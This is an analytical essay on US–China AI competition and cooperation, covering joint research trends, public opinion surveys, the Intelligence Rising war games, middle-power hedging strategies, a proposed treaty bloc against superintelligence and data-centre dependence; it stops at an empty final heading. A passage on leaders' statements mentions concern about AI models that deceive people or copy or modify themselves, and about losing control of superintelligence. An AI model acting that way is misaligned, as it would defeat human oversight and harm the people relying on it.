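This partnership has weakened. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint US–China work on AI peaked in 2019, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports. She sees research networks splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States. The article gives no figure for the decline, but *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that across all sciences, papers with authors in both countries fell from 2.71% of the world's publications in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021.

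A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are working together. If researchers in the two countries wrote 5,000 joint papers every year while the world total rose from 100,000 to 150,000, their share would drop from 5% to 3.3%. This probably explains some of the decline, because China's output has grown so fast. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, told The Wire China that researchers based in China were the corresponding authors of 40% of its articles in 2025, double the share in 2020.

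*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that more than 70% of AI papers with a Chinese author had only Chinese authors. In recent years, Chinese researchers were first authors on over 75% of the papers they wrote with Americans. First authors usually do most of the work, so Americans were not simply teaching their Chinese colleagues in these projects.

Totals for all of AI can hide differences between its branches. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared five branches using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It found that international collaboration was relatively concentrated in machine learning, the branch that produced today's frontier models. If that work depends on a few pairs of countries, a break between the two largest would damage machine learning more than other branches.

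### Joint papers on AI safety

In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. It kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. No published count seems to cover 2025 or 2026. Since joint work on AI in general has declined, China may no longer be the main partner.

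Co-authorship shows that researchers are in contact, not that their governments trust each other. China stayed in first place through the trade war that began in 2018 and through the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Scientists often choose partners for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, such as a skill their own group lacks. They also intend to publish the results, so neither side has to trust the other with a secret, whereas two governments that wanted to inspect each other's data centres would have to.

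Contact could still help if the governments later decide to cooperate. If Ding is right that sharing complex methods takes specialists who already know how to work together, a long decline in joint papers would leave fewer such specialists.

Governments can also drive apart researchers who trust each other. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published a rule that appeared to exclude any institution under US sanctions, including several Chinese AI companies. The organisers apologised and reversed the rule four days later, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. One of them, the China Association for Science and Technology, still refuses to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that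 many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". On the American side, Ren Mengye of New York University said people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

### What the public wants

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

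- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Everyone made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The table shows which features made people in each country more likely to choose a proposal.

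| Country | Purpose | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
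| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People in each of the five countries other than the two leaders preferred international rules, but only weakly. The published results imply that, across all seven countries, people chose an international proposal over a national one about 53% of the time, and a proposal that put safety first over one that did not about 61% of the time.

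The word "international" also leaves open who else would take part. A German respondent might have imagined European Union rules, and an American might have imagined rules agreed with allies. The survey did not ask whether people would accept an agreement with a rival, and it did not ask about limits on AI development, such as a cap on training compute or a pause. In all seven countries people tended to agree that AI "requires regulation", but someone could think so and still want their country to build more powerful models as fast as possible.

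The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. However, respondents to a survey described in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) did not, on the whole, reject military AI outright. The survey asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to judge six military uses that differed in how deadly they were and how much control humans kept.

The two surveys link fear of AI to different attitudes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, people who saw more risk were more likely to support military AI, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps some respondents wanted their own armed forces to have a dangerous technology before an enemy did. If so, warning the public about AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for caution.

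### What the surveys leave out

In a stag hunt, a player's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to cooperate. A survey could test this by telling some people that China was keeping to a limit on AI, telling others that it was cheating, and varying whether inspectors could check. No such experiment has turned up among recent preprints, though one may exist elsewhere. Without one, it is unclear how much public support an agreement would lose if the other side seemed likely to break it, or how much verification would restore.

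Evidence on experts is also thin. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how much machine learning researchers trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers gave the United Nations an average of 1.74, while the American public gave it 1.06. Trust in the UN is only loosely related to willingness to work with a rival, and the survey predates the chip controls of 2022. In newer surveys, researchers rate how dangerous AI is, which is a separate question from whether their country should cooperate with China.

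Answers from China are harder to interpret than the others because people there may avoid criticising the government, even in an online survey. Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention this among their study's limitations. The problem is probably worst for the choice between government and technology firms, because choosing the firms could look like a lack of confidence in the state. It is less obvious for the choice between national and international rules. Beijing says it wants the UN to play the central role in AI governance, so anyone repeating official policy had a reason to choose international rules, yet Chinese respondents preferred national ones. But Beijing also stresses national sovereignty, and some respondents may have had that in mind.

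People in some countries use the top of an agreement scale more readily than people in others. China's high score for agreeing that AI requires regulation is therefore a weaker basis for comparison than its respondents' choices between two proposals. Online panels also miss people who are rarely online, which probably distorts the samples from China, India and South Africa more than those from Germany or Britain.

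### Collections of leaders' statements

Public statements by prominent people are another place to look for common ground. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements by officials, scientists and company leaders in both countries. They searched Chinese sources for the term for artificial general intelligence, then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched English sources in a similar way.

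People in China and the United States have voiced similar worries about AI. A Chinese standards body told companies to be cautious about models that could deceive people, or copy or modify themselves. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI began to improve itself explosively, the result would be catastrophic by default. In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Senate that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes. Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

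These quotations suggest that neither side would have to explain to the other the basic idea of losing control of AI. They don't measure how common the concern is, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out debates about how likely those risks were. The same method could produce an equally long list of people in both countries who dismiss the danger. Wasil and Durgin say their method was subjective and not meant to be comprehensive.

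The collection is also somewhat dated. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes these positions as the reverse of those the two countries took two years earlier.

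Commentators still reach different conclusions about China depending on whom they quote. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes AGI as less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, and quotes Xi telling the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. A commentary from CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says the two countries are converging on safety. It cites recent public remarks about AGI and responsible deployment by the leaders of two Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai.

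What governments sign is somewhat better evidence than what individuals say, though a government that has acknowledged a danger can still decline to sign the next text about it. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that China did not sign the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) joined the companies' pledges there.

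### The Intelligence Rising games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing simulation of an AI race, played between September 2020 and July 2024. No comparable analysis of more recent games seems to have been published.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, and two technology companies, either one from each country or both American. Each turn represented about two years. A team could take up to two political actions, such as offering a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decided how to spend its AI research budget. It could keep either decision secret. All the teams moved at once, then the facilitator worked out what happened, often by rolling dice.

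The players included staff from AI companies, think tanks and insurers, along with many students. At least 39 of the games included someone working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. Of the 35 games played in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

Several things tended to happen:

- Companies sided with their own governments, and China's government and company often behaved like a single team.
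- Teams spied on each other, usually by hacking.
- The side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI.
- Governments left negotiations until late in the game, and then usually failed to find terms that both could accept.
- In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

Every team that could deploy the most advanced AI did so. Facilitators offered a delay for safety reasons in almost every game, but no team accepted, even though many players knew the risks well. The games that ended best usually involved coordination between the states, and sometimes a pause before AI reached that level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance lies in building trust over years and agreeing on treaties with thorough verification.

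### How the designers shaped the results

That conclusion depends partly on the rules. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and made cheating harder the more effort had gone into verification. Players therefore learned that verification helps because the facilitators had assumed it does, and the games do not test whether real inspectors could catch a cheat.

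The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and set up the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. Those choices made it likely that governments would always be too slow. Players also knew that the game would end, so a team could break a treaty on the last turn without facing the retaliation that a real government would.

The facilitators who ran the games also helped design them and then wrote the analysis, largely from memory. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe events as "common" or "frequent" without giving counts. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories in particular directions. They left out games that used a newer version with a wider range of prepared policies, and those games might have gone differently.

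The game had no team for middle powers. In early trials, the designers found that countries without advanced AI or direct authority over its developers had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. But a game about who builds the most advanced AI first gives little credit for supplying chipmaking machines or hosting inspectors, so it is weak evidence of how much influence such countries really have.

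### Where the evidence disagrees

In the games, players representing China's government tended to be at least as careful about safety as those representing the United States. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in China were the only respondents without a clear preference for safety over innovation. The survey is better evidence of what Chinese people think, since Americans and Europeans played most of the games. It is weak evidence of what China's government would do, because Chinese leaders do not have to follow public opinion. American leaders do not always follow it either, since US policy emphasises innovation even though Americans in the survey clearly preferred safety.

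American and Chinese scientists have written thousands of papers together, whereas players in the games quickly divided by country. Both findings can be true, because the games had no team of academics and concerned a technology that could let one country dominate the other. Scientists who are happy to publish a joint paper might not want to share anything that important, and their governments would probably not let them.

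The public statements and the games differ most on restraint. Prominent people in both countries describe AI as a possible catastrophe, yet no team of players held back a finished system for safety's sake. Neither is a good guide to what a government would do. Public statements probably overstate how much governments would give up for safety, since a leader gives up very little by making a worried speech. The games probably make people look more reckless than they would be in office, because players lose nothing if their imaginary world ends in disaster.

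## Policy analyses of middle-power strategies

Intelligence Rising had no team for middle powers. Researchers at think tanks and universities have examined these states' options more closely. Their arguments, supported by selected examples, can explain what a strategy requires and where it might fail, but can't establish how often it succeeds.

### What counts as hedging

Kuik and Jamil (2024) explain in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* that theories of international relations used to describe two main ways a weaker state could respond to a rising power. It could *balance*, by arming itself and allying with the rising power's opponent, or *bandwagon*, by joining the rising power for profit or safety. Both are forms of alignment. Since the late 1990s, scholars have increasingly used "hedging" to describe the behaviour of the many South-East Asian states that did neither.

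The best-known definition of hedging comes from the Malaysian scholar Cheng-Chwee Kuik, whose *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* describes it as a search for insurance when the stakes are high and the future is very uncertain. A hedging state makes a show of not taking sides, spreads its economic and strategic ties widely, and adopts policies that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another. Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper, for example, reassures China by promising not to join military alliances, side with one country against another, host foreign bases or threaten force. But it also warns China by adding that Vietnam would build defence ties with any power if another country threatened it with force.

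Kuik argues that hedging, which its critics often call indecision, is a deliberate choice not to take sides, and that a hedger works to keep its options open. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* quotes a similar definition, in which states "cultivate a middle position" so that they don't have to favour one side at the other's obvious expense. The difference between hedging and indecision matters most when something goes wrong, such as the loss of an American supplier, because a hedging government has already paid for an alternative and an undecided one has nothing ready.

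Outsiders can find it hard to tell a hedging government from a confused one. Kuik accepts that hedging may be instinctive, loosely coordinated and full of contradictions, and that governments almost never admit to it because admitting it would signal distrust. He also treats "non-aligned" as one of the labels that hedging governments give themselves, so his definition would probably cover both the hedging and the non-aligned versions of Tarvia.

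Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, objects that Kuik's version of hedging is a very large leftover category, containing almost every state that has not fully taken sides. Scholars using different definitions disagree about which states hedge. One pair of scholars whose work Haacke reviews counts only Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei as hedgers in South-East Asia, while another pair counts only Singapore, Malaysia, Laos and Thailand.

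Haacke would reserve the term "hedging" for the deliberate management of *risks*, which are harms that may or may not happen, as opposed to threats that a government already faces. He looks at whether leaders describe a danger as possible or present, whether their military preparations are limited, and whether they leave unclear which side they would join if the danger became real. For AI, a researcher could ask whether a government calls its dependence on foreign suppliers a risk or a threat, whether it is preparing to switch suppliers or do without one, and whether it has said what it would do if forced to choose.

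### When hedging stops being possible

Haacke argues that a state stops hedging once its leaders decide that a risk has become a threat, because they then need protection more than options. Kuik also expects hedging to end when conditions change, and he looks at whether a state sees a direct and imminent danger and whether it has a reliable patron. He classes Australia as a balancer because it worries about China and trusts its American alliance.

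The great powers can also end hedging by refusing to serve anyone who deals with the other side. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that the room for neutrality depends on how Washington and Beijing come to see AI:

- If both treat it mainly as a military resource, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners. A middle power then has to pick a patron, and prove that it is hard to replace and can protect secrets.
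- If both treat it as a product to sell, a middle power needs only enough income to buy it, and can go on dealing with both.
- If the United States restricts its models while China spreads cheap ones, a middle power has to choose between an expensive place at the frontier and a weaker but more affordable alternative. It could regret the cheap option if the restricted abilities later became essential.

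Leicht expects the outcome to depend on how useful AI is to armies, how far the best models stay ahead of freely available ones, and whether chips remain scarce. The evidence since July 2025 is mixed. China's open-weight models fit the third case, as did a short-lived US restriction on two Anthropic models. But the United States has allowed sales of some advanced chips, even to China.

Some evidence also suggests that American officials have considered demanding exclusivity. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which said that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The wording doesn't mention China, so it could also cover a project that middle powers set up among themselves.

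Kuik gives some reason to think hedging can survive such pressure, since most South-East Asian states have kept hedging through a decade of growing rivalry. His evidence comes mostly from diplomacy and defence, though, where a state can send friendly signals to both sides. An AI supplier can write exclusivity into a contract and inspect the customer's data centre for Chinese equipment, so hedging in AI is probably easier to prevent. But a supplier would find it much harder to stop a state from keeping a downloaded open-weight model in reserve.

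### What a second supplier is worth

Whether hedging is worth its cost depends on how easily a state could leave its main supplier. Suppose an American AI service is worth 100 to a state, and the best alternative is worth 70 after subtracting its price. Switching would cost 20 in new software, retraining and disruption, leaving the state with 50. The supplier can therefore extract up to 50, in money or political favours, before leaving becomes the better choice.

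Suppose the state prepares, for instance by keeping its data in a standard format and training staff on both systems, and this cuts the switching cost to 5. Leaving would then be worth 65, so the most the supplier can extract falls to 35. That saves the state 15, so if the preparation cost 10, hedging leaves it 5 better off. But the supplier, or its government, may punish the state in another way, such as with a tariff, and a penalty above 5 would more than wipe out the gain.

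These figures assume that the supplier takes everything it can. If it takes only half, preparation lowers the state's bill from 25 to 17.5, which saves less than the 10 that preparation costs. But preparation also insures against a cut-off, which would leave a prepared state with 65 and an unprepared one with 50. Leaving penalties aside, the state should still prepare if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above one in three.

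The alternative also has to withstand whatever cuts off the first supplier. Two services from different companies offer little protection if both need American chips and Washington restricts those chips. Brookings notes this weakness in Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and industry, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

### Chatham House's four strategies

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, is written for states that cannot lead in AI but don't want to give up all control over it. Hedging is one of the four strategies it covers.

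| Strategy | How it works | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Become hard to replace in one part of the AI stack | An existing industrial strength and a good forecast of demand | Large investment in one or two niches | Technology moves on, or a foreign company buys the business |
| Align | Commit to one superpower in return for access | Something to trade, such as energy, capital or a market | The patron's rules, and exclusion from the other bloc's technology | The patron's priorities change |
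| Share | Pool money, computing and bargaining power | Common threats, trust and a way to enforce discipline | Some national control | Members keep depending on American suppliers |
| Hedge | Combine systems from several countries and build the most critical ones at home | Technical skill, a varied economy and no immediate security threat | Extra complexity, and suspicion from every supplier | Dependence on one supplier builds up unnoticed |

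The Dutch company ASML is the standard example of specialisation, because it alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chatham House calls this a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. However, the Dutch government doesn't fully control who can buy the machines, since the US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some chip equipment made abroad.

Using such an advantage can also destroy it. Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that South Korea built up its own suppliers when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. A state can lose its niche to a foreign buyer, too. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. It advises governments to identify one or two promising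 niches, concentrate their money there and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers.

Chatham House uses "hedge" differently from Kuik. Japan, for example, hedges in Chatham House's sense by combining American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models and domestic telecommunications firms. This protects Japan if one company fails or raises its prices, but protects it less from a dispute with the United States. Kuik counts Japan among the states strengthening their measures against China. A government can therefore have several suppliers without hedging between the great powers.

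A state that buys from several suppliers may still find it harder to switch between them over time, because staff get used to one product, data accumulates in its format, and other software comes to depend on it. Chatham House recommends that governments buy only systems that work with competitors' products, and that they arrange replacement suppliers and emergency funds in advance. Open-weight models make this easier because a state can adapt several of them without relying on one company.

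### Full alignment, and Carney's case against it

According to Chatham House, alignment can be the most rational choice for a state with an urgent security threat, few engineers or a close relationship with a superpower. Such a state gets the best technology quickly and avoids paying for systems it may never use. In the bargaining example, it saves the 10 that the hedging state spends on preparation and gives its supplier no reason to impose a penalty. If the supplier rewards loyalty with a lower price, the aligned state could do better than the hedging one.

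A state that aligns with a superpower risks having its patron later use the power it has gained. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It recommends that states get concessions when they sign, as the United Arab Emirates did with its capital and energy, and specify in writing when the patron may suspend the service. Few states have as much to offer, and a company's written guarantee may not help if its government orders it to stop. Chatham House also wants aligned states to keep enough technical skill to leave, which requires some of the same spending as hedging.

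At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the political case against relying on one patron. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) says that countries tend to go along with the strong, hoping that compliance will keep them safe, but that it won't. He argues that middle powers that negotiate alone with a dominant power bargain from weakness and "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He expects allies to diversify and "buy insurance" against uncertainty.

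Carney accepts that this insurance is expensive, but points out that countries can share the cost. If five states like the one in the bargaining example prepare together and each pays 6 instead of 10, each gains 9. A supplier would then need a penalty above 9 to make hedging unprofitable, and would have to impose it on five customers at once.

Only one sentence of Carney's speech describes Canada's AI diplomacy. In it, he says Canada is working with like-minded democracies so that it won't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant powers and giant cloud companies. He favors different coalitions for different issues over one permanent bloc. A speech is good evidence of what a government wants others to believe, but not of how much that government will sacrifice. Carney also breaks Kuik's rule that hedgers keep quiet about hedging. Internationale Politik's *The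 Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) still calls the speech by far the best account by a Western leader of how middle powers can cope.

### Modular sovereignty and small coalitions

Brookings has a more detailed plan for sharing costs, which it calls *modular sovereignty*. Middle powers would pool the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, computing, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications. The coalition would still buy American products and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe, but have enough alternatives that no single supplier could dictate terms to it.

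Brookings proposes a coalition that would start with Europe, Japan and South Korea and focus first on AI for machines and industry, where American firms are less entrenched than in general-purpose models. China is already strong in robots and would probably win on price, so the coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system.

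Much of the demand would come from governments. Public authorities in the European Union spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Half of one per cent of that is €10 billion, as much as the public contribution planned for the EU's very large AI data centres. If governments promised to buy a fixed share of certain products from companies in the coalition, those companies could borrow against the orders. Japanese and Korean firms could compete for European contracts, and European firms for Japanese and Korean ones. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers, so the Brookings proposal would rely on national security exceptions.

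Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own capital and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European data and cloud system, had a standards association, little money and no product that any one organisation had to deliver, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The comparison is persuasive about how to organise such a project, but Airbus's product changed slowly, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year.

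The plan's largest gap is funding. Brookings estimates that the plan would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Brookings also expects Washington to object, possibly by attaching conditions to chip licences, threatening tariffs on semiconductors or using security ties to discourage members. Washington might impose the penalty described in the bargaining example before the coalition had lowered anyone's switching costs.

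Liu, of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, favours smaller groups of countries that trust one another and work on one part of the supply chain. Members wouldn't need identical laws, as long as their rules achieved the same security and accountability. Liu's example is the supply chain for chips that use light, in which a French company specialises in the base material, an Israeli company in wafers, and American and Swedish companies in lasers. No country controls the whole chain, so each has a reason to keep it working. Such a group should be quicker to set up than a continental programme, but because this one includes an American company, it offers limited protection against Washington. Liu's project has not yet tested the idea against real coalitions.

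Liu and Brookings also differ on whether to use these positions as leverage. Liu wants coalitions to use them as collective bargaining power to deter coercion. Brookings warns that presenting them as a means of pressure would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. In practice the difference may be small, because American officials know that chipmakers need European and Asian equipment whether or not anyone threatens to withhold it.

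### Whether sovereign AI wastes money

Even some supporters of a stronger role for middle powers doubt that each should build its own general-purpose model. Brookings thinks that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars are unlikely to change the balance. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls European development of frontier models economically unwise. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* also advises against it, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

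The bargaining example helps explain their doubts. If a state already has an alternative worth 70, such as a free Chinese model, a national model worth 60 adds nothing to its bargaining power. The national model would have to be better than the free one and stay better as new versions came out.

Sovereign AI makes more sense where the free model is unacceptable. Suppose regulators won't allow Chinese AI to control a power grid, and the best permitted alternative is worth only 20. With a switching cost of 20, a country would gain nothing by leaving its American supplier, so the supplier could extract the full 100. A national system worth 60 would still be worth 40 after the switching cost, which would limit the supplier to 60. This argument is much stronger for narrow projects in critical services than for a national chatbot.

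Public trust is another possible benefit. Chatham House says people may be more willing to use a national model, and that AI brings little advantage to a country whose people don't use it. But it sees serious barriers, including getting investment and access to data, and doubts that middle powers can build such models without foreign help. Adapting general-purpose models to particular fields may achieve much of the same result at lower cost.

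Spending on sovereign AI also covers electricity, data centres and skills. These stay useful whichever company has the best model, and Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage. None of these writers estimates the return on money already spent on national models.

### A bloc to press for limits on dangerous AI

All these strategies take the race between the United States and China as given. Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, want middle powers to stop that race. In their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they argue that access to AI will largely decide which countries hold power, and that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power might then ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty,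 a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". The middle power would have little or no say over whether the superpower lost control of its AI.

Their proposed treaty would work in stages:

1. It takes effect only when its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.
2. Members restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
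3. The treaty sets red lines for AI research, with a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members act together, so a superpower can't single out one of them for retaliation.
4. In extreme cases, members can claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the most dangerous research is equivalent to an armed attack.
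5. As more states join, staying out becomes more expensive. If one superpower joined, it could help to isolate the other, so each has a reason not to be last.

States that joined would accept a verification system such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That draft says its methods for finding secret projects would not prevent a state from breaking the rules openly, so it relies on enforcement for that. Amadori and colleagues propose more detailed enforcement measures.

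No state wants to confront a superpower alone, and the 20% threshold addresses this by letting each sign without having to act until enough others have signed. But GDP and population mostly measure how much the members could refuse to buy, not how much they supply that AI developers can't get elsewhere. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have far more leverage than an equally large one without them.

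Amadori and colleagues admit that the plan depends on timing. If a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory, it may accept even complete isolation for a while. The coalition would therefore be weakest when the danger was greatest, so it would have to form early, when fewer governments were convinced that the danger justified the sacrifices.

Leicht praises the proposal's honest account of what it would take to change American AI development, but argues that these requirements make it unworkable. Members would have no safe way to back out, and each could gain a great deal by deserting. For example, Washington could offer the first deserter cheap chips and early access to new models, and a second member would then have less reason to stay. Leicht also doubts that any American government would let foreigners dictate its AI policy. He thinks countries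 in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but that using it would be "economically suicidal".

He thinks campaigning for such a bloc also does harm by making AI safety look like a foreign attempt to restrain the United States. He would rather safety experts helped middle powers defend against criminals who use AI and against losing jobs and income to American companies. Amadori and colleagues could reply that none of this protects a country from a superintelligence that its makers can't control. The two sides disagree partly about how likely such a superintelligence is, and partly about whether middle powers could prevent it.

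Forethought suggests a less confrontational way to influence the leaders. Middle powers would first preserve their economic and military power by building factories, robots and chips, and by keeping any nuclear deterrent they have. They would then press for superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. Forethought proposes that they start by demanding to see the rules governing AI systems used by the American government, and by arguing that military AI should obey international law. Success at either stage would be enough. The first stage resembles what many governments already want to do for economic reasons, but the second depends on persuading Washington to accept foreign demands about its most powerful systems.

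## Measured dependence on American and Chinese AI

The value of a second supplier depends on how much a country relies on the first. Researchers have tried to measure this reliance, mostly by counting data centres, and their results vary with what they count.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The best-known counts come from the Oxford Internet Institute. Cloud companies rent out computing by *region*, a group of linked data centres in one area, and list what each region offers on their customer websites. The Oxford researchers used these listings to find where customers can rent *AI accelerators*, or AI chips.

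They began in 2023 with a pilot for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covering 187 regions of six providers in 39 economies. TIME reports that their 2024 census found accelerators for hire in only 30 countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the census led to a division of the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

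Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), extended the count to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. For each country, they asked how much AI compute is on its territory and which countries the data centres' owners and the chip suppliers come from.

Measures of a country's dependence can give completely different results depending on whether they count where its data centres are, who runs them, or whose chips they use. Suppose the invented state of Tarvia has two equally large data centres, one run by an American company and one by a Chinese company, and both use Nvidia chips. All of Tarvia's compute is on its own soil, American and Chinese companies each run half of it, and all of it uses American chips.

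ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the study's count of regions, The Decoder gives the split by owner, and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives the figures on chips.

| Level | Result | What a foreign government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 132 of 225 cloud regions have AI accelerators. They are in 33 countries, 24 of which have chips suited to training | Stop data centres on its soil from serving countries that have none |
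| Owner | American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 | Order its companies to end a service or hand over data |
| Chips | Over 95% of accelerators use American chips, and only the United States and China have domestic suppliers | Block new chips and replacements |

American companies therefore run about two-thirds of the AI regions and Chinese companies about 30%. These shares include regions inside the United States and China, so they don't show each group's share in other countries. The number of countries is slightly uncertain, since The Decoder gives 32 and Deloitte gives 34.

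The study counts cloud regions, not chips, so a region with a few old accelerators counts as much as one with thousands of new ones. It also leaves out smaller cloud companies, government supercomputers and the clusters that AI developers keep for themselves. It is therefore a better guide to what a start-up can rent than to what a government could use in an emergency.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

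Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked only at data centres outside the United States. They searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports covering 193 countries and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 of them. They recorded who operated each project and how much it cost, using investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

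| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the two leaders | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but their projects are much larger and account for 48% of the investment. The true share could be higher, since it would be 75% if Richardson and colleagues had left out projects with no known operator. But local companies may run many of those projects, in which case 48% would be closer to the truth.

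Few countries appear to hedge at this layer. In 26 countries, the only operators with recorded investment were American, and in eight they were Chinese. Few countries had both. Those eight were mostly in Africa and South Asia, and included Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. However, the search ended in late 2024, and Richardson and colleagues think it missed a good deal of Chinese activity.

An operator's nationality matters because governments can regulate their own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel a company to hand over data, even if the data is stored in another country. The host country also has jurisdiction over data centres on its territory, so the two governments may give the operator conflicting orders. Which order prevails depends on each government's power to enforce its own and on the company's cooperation.

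American cloud companies have responded to this worry with "sovereign" products that keep data and operations inside the customer's country. Stanford HAI found that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control but often rearrange dependence without removing it. Countries with no data centres of their own rely on services from abroad, and the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports.

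### The suspension of June 2026

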